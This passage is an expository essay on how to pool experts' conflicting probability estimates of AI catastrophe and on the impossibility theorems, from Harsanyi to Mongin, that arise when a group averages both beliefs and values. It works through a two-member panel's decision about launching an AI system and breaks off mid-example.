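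Different kinds of expert also disagree. In a 2022 tournament that used the same definition of catastrophe as LEAP, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among specialists and about 2% among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people chosen from opposite ends of the debate. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

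Most people who pool forecasts like these choose between the simple mean and the geometric mean of odds, which for a yes-or-no question is the same as geometric pooling with equal weights. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The simple mean of 20% and 0.12% is 10.1%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. If A and B's panel averaged its members' utilities, its limit would be 3.7%. It would then hold if it used the simple mean as its risk estimate, but launch if it used the geometric mean of odds.

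### Revising estimates before combining them

People can also try to reduce their disagreement before they pool their estimates. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and then can revise their own.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with 272 experts from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Before the second and third rounds, they saw the anonymous explanations and histograms of the group's answers. The researchers then averaged the experts' distributions, which is linear pooling.

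If governments and companies carry on as they are, the averaged probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 is 21.5% from dangerous capabilities of AI systems and 21.0% from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. It is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. With what they call pragmatic mitigations, five risks remain above 10%. These figures don't contradict LEAP's much lower ones for 2030, because the Delphi study set a far lower threshold for catastrophe. It counted more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

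The 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, measures uncertainty about the average. Individual answers varied far more, so the narrow interval does not show that the experts nearly agreed. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes, and they call such differences "disagreements the Delphi method exposes rather than resolves". They do not say in their main text how far the estimates moved between rounds, so it is hard to tell what the revising achieved. The forms for later rounds also came already filled in with each expert's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

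The choice of average affects the study's main message. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary, opens with the 18 risks at or above 10% and adds that most risk-governance frameworks would treat such a probability over five years as intolerable. A few very high answers can raise a mean to that level, so fewer risks might have reached 10% if the researchers had used medians.

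### One set of forecasts, two answers

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, offered prizes for essays that would change its views on AI. One entry, Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, used modelled forecasts to reach a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by AI that escapes human control. The simple mean of those forecasts was about 9.6%.

Bates used a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe requires six things to happen. For example, people must have strong incentives to build powerful AI systems, and safe systems must be much harder to build than unsafe ones. Survey respondents gave a probability for each step, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Bates created synthetic forecasts by multiplying one randomly chosen respondent's answer to the first step by another's answer to the second, and so on, rather than multiplying each person's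 own six answers together. Repeating this many times produced a wide spread of forecasts. About a third were below 1%, and 7.6% were above 35%.

One objection was that this treats a person's answers to different steps as independent of each other. Suppose one respondent gives each of six steps a 10% probability and another gives each 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. But if the answers are mixed at random, 63 of the 64 possible combinations contain at least one 10%, and each 10% cuts the overall probability about tenfold. The average synthetic forecast is therefore only 2.6%. Mixing doesn't distort the average if someone who is pessimistic about one step is no more likely than anyone else to be pessimistic about the others. The critics doubted that this condition holds, because people who disagree about AI tend to see the whole problem differently.

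Bates replied that the answers were more correlated than chance would explain, but mostly at one step. Bates also calculated what would have happened without the mixing.

| | Geometric mean of odds | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| **Each respondent's own six answers multiplied** | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| **Answers mixed across respondents** | 1.6% | 9.6% |

Bates concluded that the mixing might have roughly halved the result, which seemed tolerable given that the estimates ranged over several orders of magnitude. The fault the critics found is real, but the choice of mean matters more, since it changes the result at least sixfold in either row.

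A second objection was about the choice of mean. Bates presented the spread of forecasts as a spread of worlds we might be living in, and thought it more likely than not that we live in one where the risk is below 3%. But if we don't know which of those worlds we are in, the probability of catastrophe is the simple mean of the risks across them. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a gamble has a 1% or a 49% chance of success. Success pays $80 and failure costs $20. The overall chance of success is 25%, so the gamble gains $5 on average and is worth taking. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, which would make the gamble look bad.

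Bates answered that he saw no principled reason to prefer either mean. He said the essay's real message was that "means are misleading" and people should look at the whole distribution. The distribution matters to anyone who can find out which world they are in before acting, or who can choose a policy that works well in some worlds and does little harm in others. A panel that must decide today whether to launch can do neither. If it accepts Bates's distribution as a description of the worlds it might be in, the probability it needs for an expected-utility calculation is 9.6%.

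Survey answers can be several people's imperfect readings of the same evidence. If so, averaging them as if each described a separate world may be a mistake.

### When each mean is right

Much of the case for the geometric mean of odds is that it is sensitive to how small a low probability is. Suppose an outsider puts the chance of some event at 10%, and an insider with good information puts it at 1 in 1,000. If the insider's estimate were 1 in 10,000 instead, the simple mean would stay at about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop from 1.0% to 0.3%. The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether forecasters update on shared evidence before or after pooling. Some professional forecasters use it. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published seven members' views on catastrophes that might kill over a million people in a year. It used the geometric mean of odds for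 risks that called for subjective judgement, and a model's probability where it had a good model.

The simple mean is right when exactly one of several possibilities is true and each estimate assumes a different one. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of a question about "Cambridge" that might mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability of yes is 55%. LEAP's two scenarios work the same way. Someone who agreed with the median expert on both, and thought slow and rapid progress equally likely with nothing in between, should put the risk by 2100 at 6%. The geometric mean of odds would give 4.5%.

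The geometric mean of odds can be very low even when one expert thinks a disaster is as likely as not. Suppose one surveyor thinks a holiday flat has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another puts the chance at one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of their odds is about one in three million, yet few people would sleep there. Defenders of the geometric mean reply that competent surveyors would hardly ever disagree this much unless one had seen something the other had missed. That is a fair point about surveyors, whose estimates can be checked against past collapses, but it is harder to apply to AI, where the person with the tiny estimate may have either better information or too much confidence in one argument.

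In the 2022 tournament, seven participants gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of exactly zero. Under the geometric rule, a single zero makes the pooled probability zero. Analysts can leave out such answers or replace them with a small number, but the result then depends on that choice. Even without those seven participants, the estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

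Even in a larger group, one very low estimate can still lower the pooled estimate a lot. If nine people say 10% and the tenth says one in a million, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.4%. This would be reasonable if people could tell such small probabilities apart, but when researchers asked members of the public about extinction risk, changing the wording moved the median from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Experts' answers may depend less on wording, though someone who writes "0.0001%" may mean little more than "it won't happen".

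No formula that uses only the estimates can be right in every case. Suppose A, B and C are each dealt one of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B each look only at their own card, and both say that C has a 50% chance of winning. Neither has the king, because a player holding it would have said 0%. C must therefore have the king and is certain to win, even though any average of the two estimates is 50%.

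### Extremizing

Some forecasters extremize the pooled estimate, which means pushing it away from 50%. They usually do this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. For A and B, whose geometric pool is 6.2%, a power of 1.5 gives 1.7%. A power of 2 gives 0.4%, the same as multiplicative pooling.

People who extremize assume that the pooled estimate is not extreme enough, which could be because each forecaster is too cautious or because each has evidence the others lack. Tammet and colleagues work out the correct power for two forecasters in several situations. It is 1 (no extremizing) if they have the same evidence, and 2 if they have independent evidence and started from 50%. It is 4 if their evidence is independent and each is also so cautious that they report only half the log odds it justifies. When the forecasters share some evidence but each also has some of their own,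 no single power is right in every case.

The case for extremizing is weak here because much of the evidence on AI risk is public and people in the field read each other's arguments. Extremizing also assumes that 50% is the neutral starting point. If A and B had both started at 1%, the panel should side with B, but extremizing would push its estimate down.

### Tests on resolved questions

Pooling rules can be compared by testing them on questions whose answers are now known. Satopää and colleagues did this in 2014 with about 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions about geopolitics. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the simple mean or the median, and extremizing improved it further. An older experiment, which used general-knowledge questions and groups of four, found little difference between the simple mean and the geometric mean of odds. But all its probabilities were between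 5% and 95%, where the two rules usually give similar results.

A later analysis covered 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better.

| | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple mean** | 0.138 | 0.122 |
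| **Median** | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | 0.130 | 0.116 |

The geometric mean of odds scored best in both columns, but giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule did. The geometric mean of odds may have done well because forecasters on the site used to be too cautious, and it usually gives more extreme results than the simple mean. If so, any rule that made their estimates more extreme would have scored well. When the analysts extremized each mean by the amount that worked best for it, the two had identical Brier scores, although the geometric mean still did slightly better on a score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

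The evidence for extremizing was also mixed. On that harsher score, extremizing with a power of 2.5 did worse than not extremizing. A power of 1.5 did better, but the analysts chose it after seeing the results. When one of them chose the power based on the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones, the benefit almost disappeared.

Tammet and colleagues instead use simulations, in which the true probability is known, to measure what a group loses by using the wrong rule. The table shows the loss per bet for someone who bets on pooled estimates, compared with someone who knows the true probability. At a loss of 0.01, the first person has half as much money as the second after 100 bets.

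| How the two estimates arose | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplicative pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each assumes a different case, and one case is true** | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| **Each comes from independent evidence** | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| **Both forecasters overstate independent evidence** | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

The geometric mean of odds may not be a safe default for a group that doesn't know how its members' estimates arose. It is never the worst of the three rules in the simulation, but the simulated estimates are mostly moderate. If the two estimates were 20% and 0.12%, and each had an even chance of being the true risk, using the geometric mean would lose 0.14 per bet, about 70 times the figure in the first row.

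The simulations also show that the right test of a pooling rule depends on the decision. For two forecasters, all three rules in the table give a result above 50% exactly when the two estimates add up to more than 100%. Any of them will therefore do for someone who only needs to know whether an event is more likely than not, and all three score the same on a test that only counts correct yes-or-no calls. But A and B's panel has a limit of 3.7%, where the rules disagree. The Brier score gives decisions with low limits no more weight than decisions with limits near 50%, so a rule can have a good Brier score without being reliable at the low probabilities that matter most for catastrophes.

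The Metaculus test provides little evidence about such low probabilities, because its forecasts ranged only from 1% to 99%, which excludes both the sceptics' 0.12% and one in a million. Forecasters on such sites also learn from their mistakes as questions resolve, which nobody has been able to do with AI catastrophes.

Waiting to see what happens would not help much in choosing a pooling rule. A century without an existential catastrophe would favour an estimate of 1.7% over one of 10.1% by a factor of only 1.09. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. That question will resolve, but the median expert gave it 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The simple mean of these is 66.0% and the geometric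 mean of odds is 66.1%, so the outcome will be almost no help in deciding which rule to use.

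## Why a group cannot average beliefs and values and still respect unanimity

Even if A and B settle on a pooling rule, it gives them only a probability. To calculate an expected utility, the panel also needs its own utility for catastrophe. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi worked out how a group should combine its members' utilities when they agree about the probabilities. When they disagree, his answer no longer works. Later theorems show that a group that combines both beliefs and values must then sometimes overrule a preference all its members share, unless it adopts one member's beliefs and values.

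### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, concerns lotteries whose probabilities everyone knows. It assumes that each member ranks the lotteries by expected utility, that the group does so too, and that the group obeys the strong ex ante Pareto principle. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with positive weights *a* and *b*:

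*Group utility = a × (A's utility) + b × (B's utility) + a constant*

The constant only moves the zero point of the group's scale.

None of the assumptions mentions adding, and one might expect them to leave room for other rules, such as giving priority to whoever is worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example about fruit to explain where the addition comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. A fair coin decides each of these lotteries:

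| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Lottery 1** | apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob | coconuts for both |
| **Lottery 2** | apple for Ann, coconut for Bob | coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob |

Ann and Bob each have an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both lotteries, so each is indifferent between them. By the Pareto principle, the group must be indifferent too. Let the group's utility be 0 when both get coconuts. Lottery 1 is then worth half the value of pleasing both people, and Lottery 2 is worth half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob. Since the lotteries are equally good, the value of pleasing both must equal the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob. The Pareto principle therefore doesn't allow a group that dislikes inequality to prefer Lottery 1 because Ann and Bob always end up equally well off in it.

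The theorem does not determine the weights. As Mongin and Pivato recount, Harsanyi accepted in 1955 that different observers might weight people differently, but later proposed choosing utility scales that make the weights equal. They object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this choice. Amartya Sen also objected that utilities of this kind describe how people rank lotteries and need not measure how well off they are.

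The theorem implies that the panel can safely average utilities as long as A and B agree about the probabilities. Suppose B came to accept A's 1% probability of catastrophe. The expected utility of launching would be 0.49 for A and 0.97 for B. With the averaged utility of −26 for catastrophe, it would be 0.73 for the panel, halfway between them. The panel's figure would be halfway at any other shared probability too, so it could never be negative when A's and B's were both positive.

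Linear pooling also respects unanimity if the members agree about values. If A assigned catastrophe a utility of −2, as B does, but still thought the risk was 1%, A's expected utility would be 0.97 and B's 0.10. At the pooled risk of 15.5%, the panel's expected utility would be 0.535, again halfway between the two.

### Averaging both at once

A and B disagree about both the probability of catastrophe and its utility. The panel assigns catastrophe a risk of 15.5% and a utility of −26, so its expected utility for launching is 0.845 − 4.03 = −3.19. Holding is worth 0, so the panel holds, although both members want to launch. Geometric pooling lowers the risk to 6.2%, but the expected utility of launching is still negative, at 0.94 − 1.61 = −0.67. With multiplicative pooling it is 0.88 and the panel launches, but the panel must also overrule both members on some other choice.

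A table of all the ways to combine the members' probabilities and utilities helps to explain the −3.19. Each cell gives the expected utility of launching.

| | Catastrophe at −50 (A's utility) | Catastrophe at −2 (B's utility) |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk of 1% (A's probability)** | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| **Risk of 30% (B's probability)** | −14.30 | 0.10 |

The average of the four cells is −3.19. Averaging probabilities and utilities separately therefore gives the same result as averaging the expected utilities of A, B and two hypothetical people, each of whom has one member's probabilities and the other's utilities. The hypothetical person with B's pessimism and A's strong aversion to catastrophe has an expected utility of −14.30, which outweighs the other three values combined. Whether the panel should count this combination of views, which none of its members holds, depends on whether A and B's agreement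 deserves respect.

Averaging both beliefs and values respects unanimity if the two are uncorrelated across the group's members. As the table shows, if two people with the missing combinations joined the panel, its expected utility for any option would be the average of its four members' expected utilities, so it would never overrule a preference that all four shared. In the panel of two, beliefs and values are perfectly correlated, because the member who thinks catastrophe less likely also thinks it worse.

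### Four terms into two

Mongin and Pivato sketch a proof that, in a world with two states, no rule more sophisticated than averaging can avoid the conflict either.

Suppose an option leads to outcome *x* if the system is controllable and to outcome *y* if it is not. Harsanyi's theorem still applies if the panel treats whole options as if they were outcomes, because A and B can agree on the odds of a coin toss between two options even if they disagree about what the options will lead to. The panel's expected utility for an option must therefore be a weighted sum of A's and B's expected utilities for it. If *q* is the panel's probability that the system is uncontrollable, and *U* is its utility, then apart from a constant:

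*(1 − q) × U(x) + q × U(y) = a × 0.99 × U_A(x) + a × 0.01 × U_A(y) + b × 0.70 × U_B(x) + b × 0.30 × U_B(y)*

The right side has four terms and the left side has two, and the sides must be equal for every option. This can happen in only three ways:

- One of the weights is zero. Two terms then disappear, and the panel copies the other member.
- A and B have the same probabilities. The two terms for each state then have a probability in common, and what remains is Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities.
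- A and B have the same utilities. The two terms for each state then have a utility in common, and what remains is a weighted average of probabilities, which is linear pooling.

The equation has no solution because A and B differ in both probabilities and utilities, and the strong Pareto principle gives each of them a positive weight.

If both weights are 1/2, a benefit that arrives if the system is controllable adds 0.845 to the right side, and one that arrives if it is uncontrollable adds 0.155. To match this, the panel must assign a 15.5% probability to the system being uncontrollable.

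Savage's theory covers every way of matching outcomes to states, so the panel must also consider options that lead to catastrophe if the system is controllable. A catastrophe in that state adds half of 0.99 × −50 and half of 0.70 × −2, or −25.45. A catastrophe in the other state adds only −0.55, which is 2.1% of the total. The panel must therefore set *q* to 2.1%, which contradicts the earlier value of 15.5%. The new value is much closer to A's estimate than to B's because A cares far more about catastrophe, and the sum gives A's probabilities more influence wherever A has more at stake.

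The panel could still evaluate each option by averaging the members' expected utilities. Launching would score 0.295, and the panel would never go against a unanimous preference. But it would have no single probability of its own and would violate Savage's axioms.

### Three impossibility theorems

Several people proved versions of this result, with different assumptions. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) looked for a rule for every combination of opinions a group might have. They required the group's probabilities to depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities. If all members had the same probabilities, the group had to adopt them. The group's choices also had to be Pareto optimal, which means it could never choose one option if all its members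 preferred another. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that the only way to combine beliefs under these conditions is dictatorship.

This result is so restrictive because it requires beliefs and values to be combined separately. People with the same values could average their probabilities without violating unanimity. But a rule that ignores values when combining beliefs must treat them the same as people whose values conflict, so it has to adopt one member's probabilities in both cases.

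In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish considered just two people, each with fixed probabilities and utilities. They assumed that both people, and any compromise between them, follow expected utility theory. If the two differ in both probabilities and utilities, no compromise can respect all the preferences they share unless it adopts the preferences of one of them.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the analysis to larger groups using Savage's theory and showed that the conclusion depends on the form of the Pareto principle. The weak form leads to dictatorship, while the strong form makes the requirements contradict each other, so that even a dictatorship cannot satisfy them.

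Two gambles whose chances everyone knows, as in roulette, can illustrate both conclusions for the panel. The severe gamble has a 1/3 chance of catastrophe and otherwise gives the benefit. B is indifferent between this gamble and the status quo, because 1/3 is B's limit, but A much prefers the status quo. The mild gamble has a 1/51 chance of catastrophe. A is indifferent between this gamble and the status quo, and B prefers the gamble.

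Some options lead to the status quo in one state and the severe gamble in the other. B is indifferent among them all, so only A's preferences can guide the panel, and A weighs the two states using a risk of 1%. The panel therefore has to use 1% too, unless it is also indifferent. (Strictly, the weak principle applies only if B has a preference too, but an arbitrarily small improvement to an option would give B one.) Likewise, only B has preferences among options that combine the status quo with the mild gamble, so for these the panel has to use B's 30% unless it is indifferent.

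The panel can't use both numbers, so it must be indifferent between the status quo and one of the gambles. If it is indifferent to the severe gamble, its utility for catastrophe is −2, the same as B's. It is then not indifferent to the mild gamble, so it must also use B's probability, which makes B a dictator. If it is indifferent to the mild gamble instead, A is a dictator by the same reasoning.

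The strong principle rules out both dictators. If the panel copied B, it would be indifferent between the status quo and the severe gamble, but the strong principle requires it to prefer the status quo because A does and B is indifferent. If the panel copied A, it would violate the principle in the same way by ignoring B's preference for the mild gamble.

For groups of three or more, Mongin's result also requires the members' opinions to be sufficiently varied. If nobody's utilities can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the others', the group must copy one member's probabilities. If nobody's probabilities can be built this way, the group must copy one member's utilities. Without such conditions there can be other solutions, as in the enlarged panel of four, but most real groups will not happen to include the members that such a solution requires.

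### The difference from Arrow's theorem

The word "dictator" may remind readers of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the most famous result about group decisions. It concerns rules that turn members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. The rules must work for every possible set of rankings and obey the Pareto principle. They must also satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Arrow proved that only dictatorship meets these conditions.

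Arrow's theorem does not involve uncertainty, and its usual interpretation assumes that everybody knows what each option will lead to. The impossibility arises largely because the rule may use only people's rankings, which don't show how strongly they feel. A group that can measure and compare its members' utilities can avoid this result by adding them up.

That escape doesn't help the panel, because the four terms don't reduce to two even though the panel already has a number for every utility and may compare them in any way it likes. Mongin's theorem also needs no condition about irrelevant alternatives and no assumption about what the group would do if its members thought differently. The conflict arises from the opinions that A and B actually have. Mongin's dictator is therefore less powerful than Arrow's, who gets their way whatever anyone thinks. A rule that copied A today and B next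 week, after their opinions had changed, would still have a dictator in Mongin's sense each time.

Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem is closer to Arrow's. It covers all possible sets of opinions and, as Mongin and Pivato point out, uses a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### Changing the utility scale

A more practical objection is that the −26 depends on setting the status quo at 0 and the benefit at 1 for both members. On that scale, the distance from catastrophe to benefit is 51 units for A and only 3 for B. An equal average therefore gives A's range of utilities seventeen times the weight of B's, which helps explain why the panel ends up almost as cautious as A.

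Relative utilitarianism avoids this by scaling each member's utilities so that their worst outcome gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adding them up. Florian Brandl combines this method with averaged beliefs in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020).

On this scale, catastrophe scores 0 and the benefit scores 1 for both members. The status quo scores one minus the highest risk a member would accept, so it scores 50/51 (0.980) for A and 2/3 (0.667) for B, an average of 0.824. Launching has a 15.5% risk of catastrophe under linear pooling, so it scores 0.845. That is higher than the status quo, so the panel now launches, as both members want.

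The new scale changes no member's beliefs or preferences. It only raises the highest risk the panel would accept from 3.7% to 17.6%, just above the pooled estimate. But the theorem applies to any positive weights, so the panel must still overrule its members' unanimous preference on some choice.

Suppose the panel has to choose between two plans for using the system.

| | System is controllable | System is not controllable |
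|---|---|---|
| **Plan F** | benefit | 66% chance of benefit, 34% chance of catastrophe |
| **Plan G** | 99.5% chance of benefit, 0.5% chance of catastrophe | status quo |

Plan G might include an emergency shutdown that always works on an uncontrollable system but has a small chance of causing a disaster when nothing is wrong. Both members prefer plan F, and the panel prefers plan G:

| | A | B | Panel |
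|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability that the system is uncontrollable** | 1% | 30% | 15.5% |
| **Utility of the status quo** | 0.980 | 0.667 | 0.824 |
| **Expected utility of plan F** | 0.9966 | 0.8980 | 0.9473 |
| **Expected utility of plan G** | 0.9949 | 0.8965 | 0.9684 |
| **Advantage of plan F** | 0.0017 | 0.0015 | −0.0211 |

If the system is controllable, everyone rates plan F 0.005 higher than plan G. If it is uncontrollable, A rates plan G 0.320 higher, because A strongly prefers the status quo to a gamble with a 34% chance of catastrophe. A still prefers plan F overall because A thinks an uncontrollable system is very unlikely. B thinks it is quite likely but also prefers plan F, because B rates the status quo only 0.007 above the gamble. The panel averages the two losses to 0.164 and the two probabilities to 15.5%. With these averages, the expected loss from plan F outweighs its expected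 gain, so the panel prefers plan G even though both members prefer plan F.

The two members prefer plan F only slightly. On this scale, a difference of 0.0017 is equivalent to avoiding 0.17 percentage points of catastrophe risk. The panel overrules them with a much stronger preference for plan G, equivalent to 2.1 percentage points. Geometric pooling reduces the panel's preference for plan G to about half a percentage point but doesn't remove the conflict.

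With linear pooling, the panel would choose plan F if it gave B about 94% of the weight on the new scale. But as long as A has any weight, there will be another pair of options on which the panel overrules both members. The panel could also pick new weights for each decision to fit whatever A and B agree on, but it would then no longer have a utility function of its own, which was the reason for averaging their utilities.

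### Weaker assumptions

The theorem depends on Savage's axioms. The most obvious one to question is the sure-thing principle, which many people violate in Allais's example, but Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility remains if statewise dominance replaces it. Statewise dominance requires only that if one option is at least as good as another however the facts turn out, it is at least as good overall. Hardly anyone wants to give this up, and many of the theories that compete with expected utility include it.

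Giving up Savage's assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state removes the contradiction, because the panel could then choose whatever values made the two sides of the equation match. But its preferences would no longer determine its probabilities. Mongin objects that a group that wants to reason as a Bayesian needs definite beliefs.

Some theories allow values to vary with the state and use extra information to identify the probabilities. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed that even then, two people can reach a compromise that respects their shared preferences only under very restrictive conditions.

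The members might also have less precise beliefs than the theorem assumes. Suppose A puts the risk between 0.5% and 5%, and B puts it between 4% and 40%. Each judges one option at least as good as another only if that holds at every probability in their range, and otherwise leaves the question open. Eric Danan and colleagues proved in 2016 that a group of such people can respect unanimity and give everyone's values some weight if their ranges overlap. The panel would have to use only probabilities between 4% and 5%, which both members consider possible. If the ranges did not overlap, it would have to ignore somebody's values.

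Overlapping ranges are no longer enough if people find some probabilities more plausible than others. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proved that the group must then ignore somebody unless all the members share a most plausible probability. If A's single most plausible figure were 4% and B's were 4.1%, the group would have to ignore one of them, however similar their views were otherwise.

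Even identical beliefs may not be enough if the group also tries to respect its members' shared doubts. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, examine the principle that if no member judges one option at least as good as another, the group should not do so either. In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform's value depends on which of two states the world is in. In one, it is worth 30 to the first politician and −70 to the second, and in the other these values are reversed. Both politicians think each state's probability could be anything from 20% to 80%.

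Each politician gets an expected utility of 24 − 14 = 10 from the reform at the probability that suits them best. So neither can judge the status quo at least as good as the reform, and under the principle the group can't either. But the average of their utilities for the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that weights them equally must prefer the status quo, whatever probability it uses. Kurata and Nakamura proved that a group can satisfy this principle and give weight to all its members' values only if they all share one precise probability. The two politicians agree completely about what is possible, but each is reluctant to rule out the reform because the state that the other fears might occur.

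## Agreement for conflicting reasons

A group that wants coherent beliefs and values of its own must sometimes overrule a preference that all its members share. This would be easier to accept if some shared preferences deserved no deference. In a paper written in 1997 and published in 2016, Mongin argued that people who agree for conflicting reasons give a group no reason to do what they want. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, credit him with naming such agreement "spurious unanimity". Typically, people have conflicting beliefs and conflicting values, but the two conflicts cancel out, so they prefer the same option.

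### Mongin's argument

The argument is about an observer, such as a policymaker, who has to rank two options on behalf of a group. Mongin assumes that everyone in the group is rational and can explain their preferences, since confused people's preferences would be too easy to dismiss.

The observer needs a reason to rank one option above the other. A bare preference isn't a reason, since it may come from taste or from not having thought about an option's effects. The observer can't bring in outside reasons either, because under the Pareto principle the group's preference is supposed to come entirely from its members' views. That leaves only the members' own reasons, which the observer can adopt if the members share them. If the reasons conflict, the observer has to decide between them, and the Pareto principle provides no way to do so.

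Spurious unanimity gives the observer no reason to prefer either option. The observer may still support the option everyone wants, but only after judging that some members have better reasons than others, and that support is then based on those reasons rather than on the members' agreement.

Mongin's example is a proposed bridge across a river between two countries. One is poor, with old crafts, simple farming and a peaceful way of life, and the other is westernised and growing fast. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people of the poor country agree. Some of them are eager for it because they expect the neighbour's goods, people and technology to pour in and replace, within a generation, a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life and think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses. They support the bridge because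 they expect it only to make life a little more convenient.

Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do. The traditionalists, who love the old way of life, would oppose the bridge if they believed the modernisers' forecast, and the modernisers would lose their main reason for wanting it if they believed the traditionalists' forecast. Mongin concludes that the organisation should not treat the agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

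### Opposite beliefs and opposite values

A pair of bets has the same structure. Suppose A thinks an event E, unrelated to the launch, is 90% likely and B thinks it is 10% likely. A wants an outcome *c* and B wants a different outcome, *c′*. One bet yields *c* if E happens and *c′* if it doesn't. The other yields *c′* if E happens and *c* if it doesn't.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of E** | 90% | 10% |
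| **Utility of *c*** | 1 | 0 |
| **Utility of *c′*** | 0 | 1 |
| **Expected utility of "*c* if E, *c′* if not"** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Expected utility of the mirror image** | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both strongly prefer the first option because each expects to get what they want. But under either option, exactly one of them will, whether or not E happens. A group that cared equally about A and B would therefore have no reason to prefer either option once it knew whether E had happened. If it averaged their probabilities and utilities, it would give both options an expected utility of 0.5 and be indifferent. Here, indifference seems more sensible than the members' strong preference for the first option.

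People don't need to disagree this much to end up in such a case. Savage's axioms imply that any event a person thinks possible can be divided into parts of any relative size, as if by rolling a die, so a sharp disagreement can be built from a milder one. Suppose A and B agree that the system is probably controllable. Let E be the event that either the system is uncontrollable or a fair die shows a one or a two. A's probability for E is 1% plus a third of 99%, or 34%. B's is 30% plus a third of 70%, or about 53%. They therefore disagree about whether E is more likely than not.

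Suppose A and B also disagree about which of two charities should receive a donation. Both will then want the money to go to the charity B prefers if E happens and to the one A prefers if it doesn't, rather than the other way round. The die could be replaced with any chance device whose probability is between about 29% and 49%, so a disagreement about a single event produces infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity. Mongin shows that, under Savage's axioms, such cases exist whenever two people have different probabilities and rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

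### The difference from the impossibility theorem

Mongin's impossibility theorem provides a separate argument against the Pareto principle. Mongin reports that most theorists respond by keeping Savage's axioms, which they regard as requirements of rationality, and dropping the principle. But the axioms were meant for individuals, and someone still has to show that a group must obey them.

The argument from spurious unanimity doesn't depend on this. Suppose the panel avoided the impossibility result by averaging its members' expected utilities, and therefore launched. Mongin would still object that the panel had treated its members' agreement as a reason when it wasn't one. That objection assumes only that the panel should have reasons and should take them from its members.

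This argument assumes less than the theorem, but it also proves less. Accepting all the theorem's assumptions leads to a contradiction, whereas someone can reject this argument by denying that an observer needs any reason beyond the fact that everybody wants the same thing. Mongin presents the two arguments as complementary.

The theorem's proof derives the contradiction by applying the Pareto principle to at least one case of genuine agreement and at least one case of spurious agreement. The proof would fail if the principle did not cover spurious cases, so several economists have tried to restrict the principle instead of abandoning it.

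### The urn

An observer should sometimes ignore a unanimous opinion, even when the people who hold it agree about both facts and values and reason correctly. Mongin shows this with an urn of many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer who has seen neither ball asks each of them how likely it is that the two of them drew an even number of white balls (zero or two).

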